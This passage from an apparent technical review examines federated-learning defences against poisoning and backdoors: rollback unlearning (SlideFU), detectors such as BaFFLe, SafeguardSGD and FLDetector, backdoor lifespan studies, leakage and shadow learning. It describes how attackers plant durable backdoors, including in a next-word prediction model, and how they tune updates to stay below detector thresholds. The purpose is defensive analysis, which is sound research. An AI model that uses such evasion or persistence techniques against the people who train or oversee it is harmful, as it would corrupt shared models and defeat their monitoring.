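The experiments compared SlideFU with retraining, FedEraser, FedRecover, FedRemover (another recent recovery method) and plain re-averaging of the honest clients' stored updates. They measured accuracy, the F1 score and recovery time as a fraction of training time. The table summarises the results for the untargeted attack.

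| Method | Accuracy after recovery | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | Highest | Close to the original training time |
| FedRecover and FedRemover | Somewhat better than FedEraser | Shorter than FedEraser |
| FedEraser | A little below retraining | Well below retraining |
| SlideFU | Slightly above FedEraser with 20% attackers, about equal with 40% | Only slightly above re-averaging |
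| Re-averaging stored updates | Poor, sometimes worse than before recovery | Shortest |

SlideFU's clear advantage is therefore speed, which the number of client updates also shows. If the server expels 20 clients at the end of the run, retraining requires 1,500 updates from the remaining 30. FedEraser, storing every second round, requires 720 after somewhat shorter training. SlideFU requires 30, which is one round out of 50, or 2% of the original training, and the server's own calculations add little. A second alarm would double the work, but it would still be small.

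The ranking of the other methods is less certain. FedRecover was faster than FedEraser here but slower in the earlier test on a backdoored MNIST model. Running times depend heavily on the settings and on how well each research group implements its competitors' methods.

After label flipping, retraining again had a slight lead in accuracy. SlideFU's accuracy was comparable to FedEraser's and in most cases higher. Cai and colleagues suggest that SlideFU did better because it removed the attackers earlier, which left more of the run for honest training. If so, FedEraser might have matched SlideFU had it detected the attackers equally early. SlideFU's clients also resume normal training after recovery, and these later rounds can improve the model without counting as recovery time.

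The description of the attacks omits their starting round and the detection delay. If the malicious clients were active from the beginning and the server caught them soon after the window filled, the oldest model in the window would have been close to the untrained model. Rolling back three rounds would then have undone nearly the whole attack. An attack that ran unnoticed for 20 rounds would be a much harder test of a three-round window, and these experiments do not test that case separately.

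The global model's accuracy stayed high when 20% of the clients flipped labels, so a server waiting for a marked fall in accuracy might never have started the recovery.

Cai and colleagues also report significance tests on the F1 scores for the two datasets. The p-values are 0.6107 and 0.7326 under the untargeted attack, and 0.5961 and 0.7484 under label flipping. They take values above 0.05 as proof that SlideFU is stable, but such values mean only that the test did not find a difference. There may be no difference, or there may have been too few runs to detect one.

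### Longer and shorter windows

One experiment varied the window size with 40% of the clients malicious. As the window grew, accuracy rose slightly under the untargeted attack but did not improve under label flipping. According to Cai and colleagues, repeated calibration helps against the untargeted attack because its random changes push the updates far off course, while label flipping moves them only a little. They expect too many calibrations to misalign the updates, and recommend a window of moderate size.

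The gain under the untargeted attack could also come from the earlier checkpoint that a longer window restores, with calibration contributing nothing or even reducing the gain. Lengthening the window moves the rollback point back, which may give the server a cleaner checkpoint, and adds rebuilt rounds, all in the directions set by the one round of real training. The earlier checkpoint should help if the attack began before the shorter window, but the extra rebuilt rounds should usually hurt. Restoring the same checkpoints and continuing with normal training would separate the two effects.

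Accuracy is a weak measure of label flipping, so the lack of improvement under that attack is even harder to interpret. A longer window might have removed more of the attackers' influence without changing overall accuracy much. The recommendation to use a moderate window size is therefore based on a measure that might not show the main benefit of a longer window, and it doesn't account for how long an attack is likely to go unnoticed.

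### Accuracy as evidence of removal

Cai and colleagues cite backdoors as one reason a poisoned model needs unlearning, and note that a backdoor may keep affecting the model's predictions. However, their experiments do not include a backdoor attack. The targeted attack they test is label flipping, and they do not report its success rate, which would be the share of images from the attacked class that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class.

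The F1 score helps a little, since it responds more strongly than accuracy when a model loses a whole class. If a model labels every coat as a shirt but is otherwise perfect on ten equally common classes, its accuracy is 90% and its F1 score averaged over the classes is about 87%. But if it mislabelled only a fifth of the coats, both measures would be about 98%, and this remnant of the attack would be hard to distinguish from ordinary error. Neither measure would be of much use for a backdoor.

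Another recovery experiment shows that a recovered model can be accurate on normal inputs and still contain a backdoor. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning*, tested FedRecover on a model with a backdoor. With federated averaging and no interference, the recovered model had an error rate of 5% on normal inputs and an attack success rate of 0%. When malicious clients poisoned the recovery with BadUnlearn, an attack designed for that purpose, the error rate was 4%, but the backdoor worked on 98% of triggered inputs.

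FedRecover differs from SlideFU, and the attackers in this experiment were still active during recovery. A backdoor can survive SlideFU even without active attackers if it was already in the checkpoint at the start of the window. In either case, someone measuring only accuracy would have no reason to prefer the clean model to the backdoored one.

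## Detecting the attack and dating its start

A sliding window can undo an attack only if the server detects the attack before discarding the last clean checkpoint. The server also needs an estimate of a, the first poisoned round, because detection alone does not show which checkpoints are clean.

### Attacks that cause no jump

The idea of rolling back after a sudden loss of accuracy is older than SlideFU. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) considered returning to the model of a few rounds earlier whenever the training error rose unusually, but rejected the idea because their attack would not have triggered it. In each round, the malicious clients work out which way the global model would move without them, then choose updates that push it as far as possible the other way. The training error still fell until the model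 converged, but the final model was much worse than it would have been without the attack.

Fang and colleagues also tried a more generous strategy on MNIST, in which the server picks, in hindsight, the global model with the lowest test error from the whole run. The table gives the error rates of the chosen models. Krum is a rule that keeps only the client model closest to its neighbours.

| Combining rule | No attack | Attacker sees only its own clients' data | Attacker sees all clients' data |
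|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 69% | 70% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 12% | 18% |
| Median | 6% | 11% | 32% |

The attackers poisoned every round, so the only clean checkpoint was the untrained model. If they had started late in training, after the error had levelled off, the same damage would probably have appeared as a rise in error. The objection to accuracy alarms is therefore strongest for attacks that begin early. An accuracy alarm compares the model with its own earlier versions, but the harm is the difference between the model and the one honest training would have produced, which the server never sees.

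Backdoors are even harder to detect with an accuracy-based alarm, because they barely affect accuracy. The server cannot measure the attack success rate instead, because only the attacker knows the trigger, so it needs an indirect sign of the attack.

### BaFFLe: rolling back one round

In *BaFFLe*, Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020) look for signs of an attack in the model's errors on individual classes. They expect a new backdoor to also change how often the model misclassifies one or a few ordinary classes. An attacker can tune the poisoned model to avoid this change on its own data but cannot see other clients' data, so BaFFLe has those clients check the model.

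After each round, the server sends ten randomly chosen clients the new global model and the last ℓ+1 models that it accepted. Each client runs all of them on its own data. For each class, it calculates the share of its data that belongs to the class but is misclassified, and the share that is wrongly assigned to the class. With ten classes, this gives 20 error rates per model. The client then calculates how these rates changed from each model to the next, and checks whether the latest changes are an outlier using the local outlier factor, which compares a point's distance from its nearest neighbours with those neighbours' distances from their own. If the factor is higher than the average for recent accepted models, the client votes to reject the new one.

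In BaFFLe, if at least q clients vote to reject the new model, the server discards it and continues from the previous one. This one-round rollback also discards the round's honest updates, but it needs no calibration and no list of suspects. The attacker stays in the system and can try again. Unlike SlideFU, BaFFLe works with secure aggregation, because the clients judge only the global model.

Malicious clients can also vote, so they can block clean models if q, the number of votes needed to reject a model, is too low. If q is too high, the honest clients who notice a problem cannot reject a poisoned model. Andreina and colleagues use q = 5 by default. They estimate that their scheme can tolerate three malicious voters out of ten if half of the honest voters misjudge a model.

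BaFFLe was tested on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and on FEMNIST, a large collection of handwriting, with 3,550 clients. One malicious client sent three poisoned updates, five rounds apart, after the model had stabilised. On CIFAR-10, the client planted a backdoor that made the model classify cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. On FEMNIST, it relabelled a whole class, which should be easier to notice in the class errors. The table shows the results when only clients voted. The ranges cover three ways of dividing the data between the clients and the server.

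| Look-back ℓ | CIFAR-10 attacks missed | CIFAR-10 false alarms | FEMNIST attacks missed | FEMNIST false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0–10% | 0.7–2.1% | 100% | 0% |
| 20 | 0% | 2.1–2.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 20–60% | 0–2.1% | 0–10% | 0% |

On FEMNIST, the method detected no attacks with ten rounds of history and all of them with 20. On CIFAR-10, detection was worse with 30 rounds than with 20 in all three divisions of the data. Andreina and colleagues suspect that a longer history contains many small outliers, which make a new one stand out less. They chose ℓ = 20, at which false alarms would waste about three rounds in every hundred on CIFAR-10. That is a small loss compared with a false alarm in SlideFU, which rewinds the whole window and expels a fixed share of the clients.

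BaFFLe was also tested against an adaptive attacker, which tuned its update until the backdoored model passed the check on the attacker's own data. When only clients voted, BaFFLe missed 11% of these attacks in one of the three divisions of the data and none in the other two. When the server checked the model alone, it missed a third of the attacks in two of the three divisions. This supports the idea that the attacker's ignorance of other clients' data protects the model.

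### Looking back is not rolling back

BaFFLe's look-back window and SlideFU's rollback window both hold recent rounds, but for different purposes. BaFFLe uses its ℓ+1 models to establish what normal change looks like, and its server never goes back more than one round, however large ℓ is. Increasing ℓ changes only the sensitivity of the alarm, and on CIFAR-10 increasing it too far made the alarm worse. SlideFU's W rounds determine how far back the server can go, so a good value for one window is no guide to the other.

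Because BaFFLe rolls back only one round, it also has to catch an attack almost immediately. It looks for a sudden change between models, so if it accepts a backdoored model, the next model inherits the backdoor and may look normal by comparison. The server also adds the accepted model to the history it treats as clean. BaFFLe might still detect a later poisoned update, but rolling back one round would restore a model that already contains the backdoor.

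The attack in these tests was also the kind most likely to cause a sudden change, since a single client tried to replace the whole global model in one round. In *Never Too Late*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) tested an attack spread over several rounds. Three malicious clients out of 100 poisoned an MNIST model in five rounds and behaved honestly for three rounds between attacks. The backdoor reached a success rate of about 94% while normal accuracy stayed stable. FedCav, a defence in which clients report how large the global model's errors are on their data, gave no warning in any of the five attack rounds. BaFFLe's class-by-class comparison is finer and might do better, but an attacker who can wait could make each change smaller by spreading the attack over more rounds.

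### Why a detector needs memory

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that a server cannot fully defend against such a patient attacker if it judges every round separately. The result covers any rule whose output would stay the same if the server shuffled the clients' names in each round, including the median, the trimmed mean and Krum.

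The server can detect some attacks only if it knows which client sent each update. Suppose 100 honest clients train a one-parameter model on noisy data. In each round, each client has a 10% chance of sending +10 and otherwise sends 0, so the correct average is +1. Suppose instead that 80 honest clients always send 0, and that about ten of 20 coordinated attackers send +10 each round. The correct average is then 0. In both cases the server receives about ten values of +10 and 90 zeros, so it has to treat the cases alike if it doesn't know who sent each value. If it does know, it can easily tell them apart after a few dozen rounds, because every client sometimes sends +10 in the first case, while only the same 20 clients do in the second.

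Karimireddy and colleagues show that the resulting error is at least proportional to

δσ² / μ

where δ is the share of attackers, σ² is the variance of the honest clients' noise and μ is the curvature of the error function. More training does not remove this error. Noisier data give attackers more room to hide, and a flatter error function lets the same push carry the model further.

Their remedy is momentum, in which each client sends a running average of its gradients instead of only the latest one:

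new average = (1 − β) × latest gradient + β × previous average

With β at 0.9, momentum averages updates over roughly the last ten rounds. Noise in honest updates largely cancels out over that time, but a steady push in one direction does not, so a robust combining rule can limit that push more easily. Momentum does not identify the attackers or show when they began, so a server cannot use it to decide when to roll back or how far. It could still reduce the damage done before an alarm.

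### Adding up the evidence

*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes SafeguardSGD, which uses clients' past gradients to decide which clients to expel. The server adds up each client's gradients over two windows, which lasted one and six passes through the training data in the experiments. In each window, it finds a client whose total is close to the totals of more than half of the others, and expels any client whose total is too far from that one. The sums reset to zero at the end of each window.

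This works because honest noise partly cancels over time, moving a client's total by an amount proportional to √t after t rounds, while an attacker's deliberate push moves it in proportion to t. In one of the experiments, the attackers shifted their gradients by 0.3 times the standard deviation of the honest ones. For a single parameter, that shift is easy to miss in one round. After 100 rounds, the drift is 30 standard deviations and the typical noise is 10, so a server that expels clients at three times the typical noise would expel the attackers at that point. If the attackers halve the shift, the same test takes 400 rounds. Real networks have many parameters, which changes the numbers, but a weaker attack still takes disproportionately longer to detect. If the sums restart before the drift crosses the threshold, the server never detects it.

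Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with ten clients, four of them malicious. Under the attack with small shifts, SafeguardSGD reached about 92% accuracy, as good as training without attackers, while the best older method reached 33%. It caught none of the clients that flipped labels, but accuracy did not drop. When they designed an attack to stay just below SafeguardSGD's thresholds, the server caught none of the attackers, and accuracy fell only to about 89%. Their theory predicts this, since it guarantees that an attacker who stays within the thresholds can do little to slow convergence. This guarantee is less reassuring for backdoors, because a model can converge well with a backdoor in it.

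The method also assumes that all clients draw their data from the same source, which is rarely true in federated learning. In the three-client example, honest training settles at 2.90, where B still sends −0.45 in every round because its own best value is 2. After ten rounds, B's total is −4.5, and it keeps moving further from zero although nobody is attacking.

*FLDetector* (2022) reduces this problem by comparing each client with its own past. It predicts a client's next update from the previous one and the change in the global model, using the same kind of curvature estimate as FedRecover. A client's suspicion score is the distance between its actual and predicted updates, averaged over the last ten rounds. Suppose C in the three-client example sends +20 in both of the first two rounds. If the server has the correct value of J, −0.5, it predicts A's and B's second updates exactly, even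 though both have changed sign. For C it predicts 17.7 and receives 20. FLDetector therefore gives the highest suspicion score to C, the malicious client, whereas SlideFU's trust factor gave C the highest possible score.

But if C trained normally on falsified data, it would also move halfway to its best value each time, and its updates would match the predictions exactly. FLDetector detects inconsistent updates, so it may miss an attacker whose updates are wrong but follow a predictable pattern.

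Detection also takes time. In one experiment, the attack began in round 50 and FLDetector flagged the attackers at about round 60. We would expect a delay of this size from averaging scores over ten rounds. If a client scores 1 while honest and 3 while attacking, its average is only 1.2 after one poisoned round and 2 after five. Averaging over fewer rounds would catch attackers sooner but would mistake more honest clients for attackers. After detection, the server in *FLDetector* restarts training, so it doesn't need to date the attack. With its default window, SlideFU would have restored θ_57, which already included seven or eight rounds of poisoning.

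Ten rounds is also optimistic, because a detector receives data on a client only when that client takes part. In the FEMNIST experiment with BaFFLe, the server chose ten of 3,550 clients per round, so each took part about once every 355 rounds. Collecting ten updates from one client would take about 3,550 rounds. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a method that may help when clients rarely take part. The server generates a synthetic dataset from the sequence of past global models and uses it to tell malicious clients from honest ones.

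Using clients' past behavior to detect attackers also depends on stable identities. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if different clients can be malicious in each round, their impossibility result applies to every method, and they suggest registering participants in advance. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) demonstrates the problem by simulating training with momentum on three clients. When the role of attacker moved between them, the error stopped falling while it was still high, whatever the momentum setting. SafeguardSGD can cope with some switching if it readmits all clients at the end of each long window, but it then has to detect any remaining attackers again.

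### Tracing the attack rounds afterwards

Zeng and colleagues assume that the alarm has failed and that someone later catches a single triggered input while the model is in use. They also assume that the server has kept every global model, every update and a record of who took part in each round.

The server runs the triggered input through each stored global model and compares the output with the finished, backdoored model's output. High similarity shows only that the backdoor was present by that round, because later models inherit it, so the server looks for rounds where the similarity changes abruptly. It measures similarity in three ways, applies three outlier-detection algorithms and flags a round if a majority of them agree. The table shows how well this worked when every attacker used the complete trigger.

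| Number of attack rounds | MNIST: flagged rounds that were real attacks | MNIST: attack rounds found | Fashion-MNIST: flagged rounds that were real attacks | Fashion-MNIST: attack rounds found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82% | 58% | 86% | 63% |
| 5 | 85% | 61% | 87% | 57% |
| 12 | 87% | 48% | 88% | 35% |

The server finds a smaller share of long attacks because, once the backdoor is well established, further poisoned updates hardly change the output. Only the first attack round matters for choosing a rollback point. It may be easier to find than the later ones because the backdoor is new, but these averages don't measure how often the server finds it. If the server wrongly flags an earlier round, it rolls back too far and repeats some training, whereas missing the first attack round can lead it to restore a poisoned model.

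To find the attackers, the server looks for clients that took part in several of the flagged rounds. Zeng and colleagues calculate that an attacker is at least 25 times as likely as an honest client to appear in both of two attack rounds. But with three attackers and 97 honest clients, an average of about one honest client and 0.75 attackers would appear in both rounds, which helps explain the modest results. With three attackers on MNIST, 69% of the clients the server identified as attackers were attackers, and it found 83% of all attackers. With ten attackers, these figures fell to 53% and 48%.

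The server then subtracts the suspects' updates from the finished model and rescales the result. On MNIST, this reduced the attack success rate from 98% to 6%, and accuracy fell from 98.5% to 96.9%. Subtraction failed badly in Cao and colleagues' experiments, where a large share of the clients attacked in every round. In this test, a few clients attacked in a few rounds, starting when the model had nearly converged, so the honest updates had probably corrected much less of the damage. When each attacker planted only part of the trigger, the repaired model still gave the attacker's answer on 18% of triggered inputs.

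Someone may catch a triggered input only months after training, when a server with a short window has already discarded its records of the attack rounds. However, dating the attack requires only the global models. With 50 clients per round, the updates take up about 50 times as much space as the global model. A server could therefore keep every round's global model and limit only the updates to a window. It could then restore any earlier checkpoint and continue with ordinary training, though it could not calibrate updates it had discarded.

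## How long poisoning lasts after the attacker leaves

A server that expels the attackers may not need a perfectly clean checkpoint. Rolling back to a checkpoint saved after the poisoning began does little harm if honest training removes the remaining poison within a few rounds, but it leaves the model compromised if the poison lasts for a thousand rounds. Experiments have found both quick recovery and long-lasting poisoning.

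### Measuring lifespan

The lifespan of a backdoor is the number of rounds for which it stays above a set success rate after the last poisoned update. Dai and Li (2023), in *Chameleon*, define it as

L(γ) = max{t : s(θ_t) > γ} − t_0

Here t_0 is the round of the last poisoned update, s(θ_t) is the attack success rate of the global model after round t, and γ is the threshold, usually 50%. To measure a lifespan, researchers let simulated attackers poison training for a fixed number of rounds and then remove them. Honest clients continue training, and the researchers test the global model on triggered inputs after each later round.

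*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) proposed measuring the lifespan of poisoning after an attack ends, but its wording and formula differ. The wording refers to the first round in which the attack's success rate is below a threshold, while the formula uses the last round in which the rate is above it. Suppose an attack ends in round 100, and the success rates in the next five rounds are 80%, 60%, 45%, 55% and 40%. At a 50% threshold, the formula gives a lifespan of four rounds, although the rate first fell below 50% in the third. These rounds can be far apart when the success rate fluctuates. If the rate is still above the threshold when the experiment ends, the measured lifespan is only a lower limit.

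### Early and late poisoning

The effects of label flipping usually fade quickly. Tolpegin and colleagues had 5 of their 50 clients flip labels during only the first 75 of 200 rounds. Accuracy on the attacked class recovered soon after the flipping stopped, and the final models were about as good as unpoisoned ones. A few CIFAR-10 runs took another 50 to 100 rounds to reach that level.

In a second experiment, the attackers were active from round 75 to the end. The damage rose and fell with the number of attackers among the five clients the server selected each round. On Fashion-MNIST, with coats relabelled as shirts, the final model recognised 51.5% of coats if the last round included an attacker and 89.6% if it did not. One honest round could therefore undo much of the damage, because the honest clients held correctly labelled coats. Late label flipping does more harm to the finished model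 than early flipping because it leaves too few honest rounds for this correction.

Other kinds of poisoning can be harder to reverse. In *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning*, Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp (2025) trained MNIST classifiers for ten rounds with a quarter of the clients malicious. The attackers either flipped labels or sent fake updates that pulled the global model towards a randomly initialised one. The table gives the final accuracy of a convolutional network.

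| Attack | No attack | Middle three rounds | Last three rounds | All ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 94% | 94% | 76% | 88% |
| Fake updates | 94% | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The convolutional network recovered almost fully from label flipping in the middle of training, even with few honest rounds left. After fake updates at the same stage, its accuracy was still close to chance, though it might have recovered with more than the three or four honest rounds it had. A support vector classifier, a simpler model, returned to its normal 90% accuracy after the same fake updates, so the type of model also matters. Oddly, flipping labels in all ten rounds did less harm than flipping them in the last three, and small differences in these results probably mean little.

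### Why backdoors fade at all

A backdoor can fade even if no honest client holds a triggered input. According to Zhang and colleagues, the backdoor depends on certain parameters having certain values, and honest clients sometimes change those parameters while improving the model on its normal task. This becomes more likely with each additional round.

A backdoor's lifespan depends heavily on the chance that an honest round erases it. In a simplified model where that chance is 5% per round, about half of backdoors survive for 13 rounds. If the chance is 1%, about half survive for 69 rounds. Real backdoors usually weaken gradually instead of vanishing in a single round, but those that honest updates rarely disturb still last much longer.

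A backdoor planted early in training tends to vanish quickly because the honest updates are still large and change much of the model. Near convergence the updates are smaller, and a backdoor is more likely to survive them, so durability experiments often start from a mature model. In Dai and Li's main tests, the attackers waited until round 1,800.

In most early measurements, the poisoning did not last long. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, on a next-word prediction model trained on Reddit posts, an ordinary backdoor fell below 50% success after 11 rounds and to zero after 24. The Neurotoxin attack stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170. In another experiment, the ordinary backdoor lasted 78 rounds when its trigger was a three-word phrase but only 32 when it was a single common word. Honest clients' text contains the single word more often, so their training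 interferes more with that backdoor. Neurotoxin lasted 123 rounds with the phrase and 122 with the single word.

### Overlap with honest data

Dai and Li tested which kinds of honest data affect how long a backdoor lasts. They planted a backdoor that made a CIFAR-10 model classify cars in front of striped walls as birds, and then removed one class of image at a time from the data of the honest clients that trained afterwards. The backdoor lasted much longer when they removed ordinary cars and faded sooner when they removed birds. Removing other classes made little difference.

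Ordinary cars resemble the triggered ones, so training the model to label ordinary cars correctly also weakens the link between triggered cars and the label "bird". Training on real birds helps preserve that link, because it reinforces the label the backdoor relies on. Honest data can therefore either erase or sustain a backdoor, even if no honest client holds a triggered image.

The trigger can matter as much as the attack. With the Chameleon attack, the striped-wall backdoor had a lifespan of 1,106 rounds at a 50% threshold, while a backdoor on cars with racing stripes lasted 264. With the best of three older attacks, the same two backdoors lasted 283 and 70 rounds. Dai and Li attribute the difference between triggers to the striped walls looking much alike, which makes them easier for the model to learn as one feature, while racing stripes differ in colour and position from car to car.

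The server's defences and the network also affect how long a backdoor lasts. Another Chameleon backdoor made a model trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, mistake bicycles on a black background for castles. The table shows its lifespan under different defences. All four cases include norm clipping, which limits the length of each update.

| Defence | Lifespan at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|
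| Norm clipping only | 661 rounds |
| With a little random noise added | 150 rounds |
| With FLAME, which discards outlying updates, clips the rest and adds noise | 102 rounds |
| With Krum | 72 rounds |

A defence can shorten a backdoor's lifespan by weakening it while the attackers are still active or by changing the training that follows, and these figures do not separate the two effects. At a 40% threshold, a deeper network reduced the lifespan of an ordinary striped-wall backdoor from 215 rounds to 13. It reduced the lifespan of Chameleon's striped-wall backdoor from 1,120 rounds to 567, but Chameleon's racing-stripe backdoor lasted longer in the deeper network. A backdoor's lifespan in one system therefore does not reliably predict its lifespan in another.

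### Backdoors that last a thousand rounds

*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a backdoor attack called EDBA on CIFAR-10 with FLAME as the defence. The malicious clients took part in the first 400 rounds and then left. EDBA's success rate stayed high and stable for more than 1,000 rounds, while those of Neurotoxin and a simpler attack gradually declined. The 1,000 rounds may include the 400 with attackers present, in which case the backdoor survived at least 600 rounds of honest training.

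These attackers were active from the beginning, so an early start does not guarantee that a backdoor will fade. But they also stayed for 400 rounds, by which time the model was much more mature. The paper suggests that servers archive past global models so they can roll back after identifying an attacker, and reports that this worked in a preliminary test.

*DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested a far more limited attacker. The attacker controlled one client out of 100 and could attack only in the first 50 rounds, starting from a clean, already trained model. The server selected ten clients per round, so the attacker could expect to take part about five times. Under two defences, FoolsGold and RFA, the backdoor's success rate still stayed close to 100% through round 2,000, about 1,950 rounds after the attack ended. With the trimmed mean, the backdoor remained effective for up to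 1,200 rounds.

The result under FoolsGold is less surprising given that this defense reduces the influence of clients whose updates are suspiciously alike, which does little against an attacker working alone. RFA is a more relevant test. It replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. All the experiments used a single random seed, so they do not show how much persistence varies from run to run.

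More importantly, a trigger can work on a model that was never poisoned. Qin and colleagues noticed that in some runs Krum had rejected every malicious update, yet the trigger still worked on 40% to 50% of inputs. They then tried a DOPA trigger on a clean CIFAR-10 model, and it worked on 50.4% of inputs. The trigger had apparently exploited a weakness that models of this type develop through normal training.

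By the usual 50% threshold, that clean model would count as permanently backdoored. Some of DOPA's persistence may therefore not come from poisoned updates, and neither rollback nor retraining from scratch would remove that part. The effect depends on the task. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the attack succeeded on less than 1% of inputs when the server used Krum. To measure how much of a backdoor survives, researchers need to compare its success rate with the trigger's success rate on a model that was never attacked.

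### How the threshold changes the answer

The choice of threshold matters even more in *STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), which simulated four agencies training a shared model to detect crimes and other anomalies in surveillance video. One agency, which held 38% of the training videos, taught the model to classify anomalies in dark footage as normal. Starting in round 50 of 1,000, the agency poisoned either every round or only some rounds of a short attack phase. The 919 rounds after that phase were honest.

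The intermittent attack was harder to notice because it lowered normal accuracy by 1.7 points on average under federated averaging, compared with 7.5 for the continuous attack. It was also weaker, with an average peak success rate of 57% compared with 77%. The table shows how many rounds each backdoor took to settle below various success rates, in the attack setting where the intermittent backdoor lasted longest. The method cannot record times shorter than 20 rounds.

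| Threshold | Intermittent attack | Continuous attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 20 |
| 40% | 20 | 22 |
| 30% | 40 | 26 |
| 25% | 250 | 53 |
| 20% | Not within 919 | Not within 919 |

At the usual 50% threshold, both backdoors disappeared as soon as the method could register it. At 20%, neither disappeared during the experiment.

Intermittent poisoning lasted longer than continuous poisoning on average, but the difference comes from one of five attack settings, in which intermittent poisoning lasted 250 rounds and continuous poisoning 53. At the 25% threshold, the averages over all five settings are 120 and 82 rounds, respectively. Without that one setting, they are 88 and 89. With FedProx, a variant of federated averaging that discourages clients from moving far from the global model, continuous poisoning lasted longer on average, at 136 rounds compared with 119.

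Kaur and colleagues also report that the success rate of intermittent backdoors was above 25% for an average of 336 rounds, which were not necessarily consecutive. In the setting with the 250-round result, the count was 382, so the success rate must have risen above 25% again after it had supposedly settled. Dai and Li's formula would give a lifespan of at least 382 rounds in that setting.

Kaur and colleagues conclude that honest training alone cannot remove such backdoors. The results at low thresholds do not support so strong a conclusion. An unattacked detector also misses some crimes in dark footage, and the thresholds do not subtract those errors. A remaining attack success rate of 20% could reflect a persistent backdoor, normal difficulty with poor images, or both. Even a small remaining effect might matter to an operator, since missing even a few more crimes is harmful.

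### Backdoor leakage

Lifespan experiments assume that the attackers leave, but in a long-running system some may stay. A defence may stop most of their poisoned updates in every round, but the few it misses add up until the model has a complete backdoor. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) call this backdoor leakage in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*.

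Suppose 100 clients take part in each round, three of them are malicious, and the defence blocks 99% of their updates. One poisoned update then gets through about every 33 rounds, or about 360 over 12,000 rounds. If the effect of each one fades within 33 rounds, honest training can keep up. If it lasts longer, the next poisoned update builds on what remains of the last, so small failures of a defence are much more serious when backdoors are durable.

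In the experiments, 3% of the clients were malicious and attacked throughout training. On EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, the attack's success rate eventually approached 100% under every existing defence tested, including Multi-Krum, FLAME, FoolsGold, RFA and norm clipping. It is unclear how quickly the poison leaked through, because the paper gives the length of training as 12,000 rounds in one place and 1,200 in another. The server also has no obvious round to return to, because the poison entered in small amounts throughout the run.

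### Shadow learning

One answer to leakage is to stop training before the model learns the backdoor. With 3% malicious clients, the EMNIST model reached 99% accuracy on normal inputs while the attack success rate was still at most 1%. With 25%, the model learned the backdoor faster than the normal task, so stopping early would not have helped. A model that stops training also cannot adapt when the clients' data change.

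Wang, Hayase and colleagues propose shadow learning, which gets around these problems by using two models. The server trains the first, the backbone, continuously on all clients' updates, including the malicious ones, so it keeps up with changing data but acquires the backdoor. The server trains the second, the shadow model, from scratch, using only updates from clients that pass a filter. The filter lowers the share of attackers. The server stops training the shadow model once its accuracy on the attacker's target class levels off, and trains a new shadow model when the data for that class change noticeably.

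Every input goes to the backbone first. The system accepts any answer other than the attacker's target label, because the backdoor can only produce that label. If the backbone gives the target label, the shadow model decides instead. For example, if the backdoor makes the backbone classify stop signs as yield signs, the shadow model rechecks every sign that the backbone classifies as "yield".

With 3% malicious clients, this reduced the attack success rate to 0.13% on EMNIST and 0.92% on CIFAR-10. The next table shows success rates with more attackers. In the first four rows, every client has a similar mix of data.

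| Dataset and defence | 15% malicious | 25% | 35% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, best existing defence | 98.7% | 98.9% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| EMNIST, shadow learning | 0.7% | 1.0% | 3.1% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10, best existing defence | 75.8% | 87.3% | 89.0% | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-10, shadow learning | 1.4% | 3.6% | 9.7% | 18.7% |
| EMNIST with uneven data, shadow learning | 3.1% | 3.8% | 8.4% | 11.1% |
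| EMNIST with uneven data, shadow learning with less information | 57.2% | 59.1% | 67.6% | 73.6% |

The last row shows how much less effective the filter is when the server gets less information. In the standard version, each client sends the average of the network's internal representations of its examples from the target class, which reveals something about the client's data. In the other version, the client averages over all its examples instead. This works well when clients have similar data, but when they do not, the filter can no longer distinguish an attacker from an honest client with unusual data.

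Using both models also protects accuracy when the data change. In one test with 15% malicious clients, examples of four characters became ten times rarer partway through training. Shadow learning kept 99.7% accuracy with an attack success rate of 1.0%. Predicting with the shadow model alone gave a much worse combination of accuracy and attack success rate, because that model had seen too few of the rare characters. Retraining a single filtered model from scratch every 400 rounds did even worse.

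The server needs some idea of which label the attacker is targeting. When it could narrow the target down to nine of the ten classes, the attack success rate stayed near zero. With no information about the target, protection was somewhat weaker. The method also assumes that malicious clients falsify only their data and otherwise follow the training procedure, and that the server knows an upper limit on their share. An attacker who sends an arbitrary update, such as the +20 in the three-client example, violates the assumption that clients follow the training procedure.

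## How long a fixed window must be

A rollback gives a clean restart only if the server still has a model from before the attack. The oldest model in the window is θ_(d−W) and the last clean one is θ_(a−1), so d − W must not exceed a − 1. This gives the condition

W ≥ d − a + 1

The window must be at least one round longer than the detection delay. Suppose the first poisoned update arrives in round 20 and the alarm comes in round 40. The server needs a window of 21 rounds to restore θ_19, the last model before the poisoning. A three-round window restores θ_37, which contains 18 rounds of poisoning.

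The operator has to choose W before knowing a or d, so the window should cover the longest delay the operator wants to survive, which can be much longer than the average. *Sharp Gaussian approximations for Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) reports simulations of attacks that began at step 250 of 500. For every attack except the weakest, which usually went undetected, the mean alarm step was between 335 and 412. If each step were a round, these means would require windows of 86 to 163 rounds. For the attack with the latest mean alarm, the 95% range extended to step 482, which would require a window of 233 rounds.

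### A simple model of leftover poison

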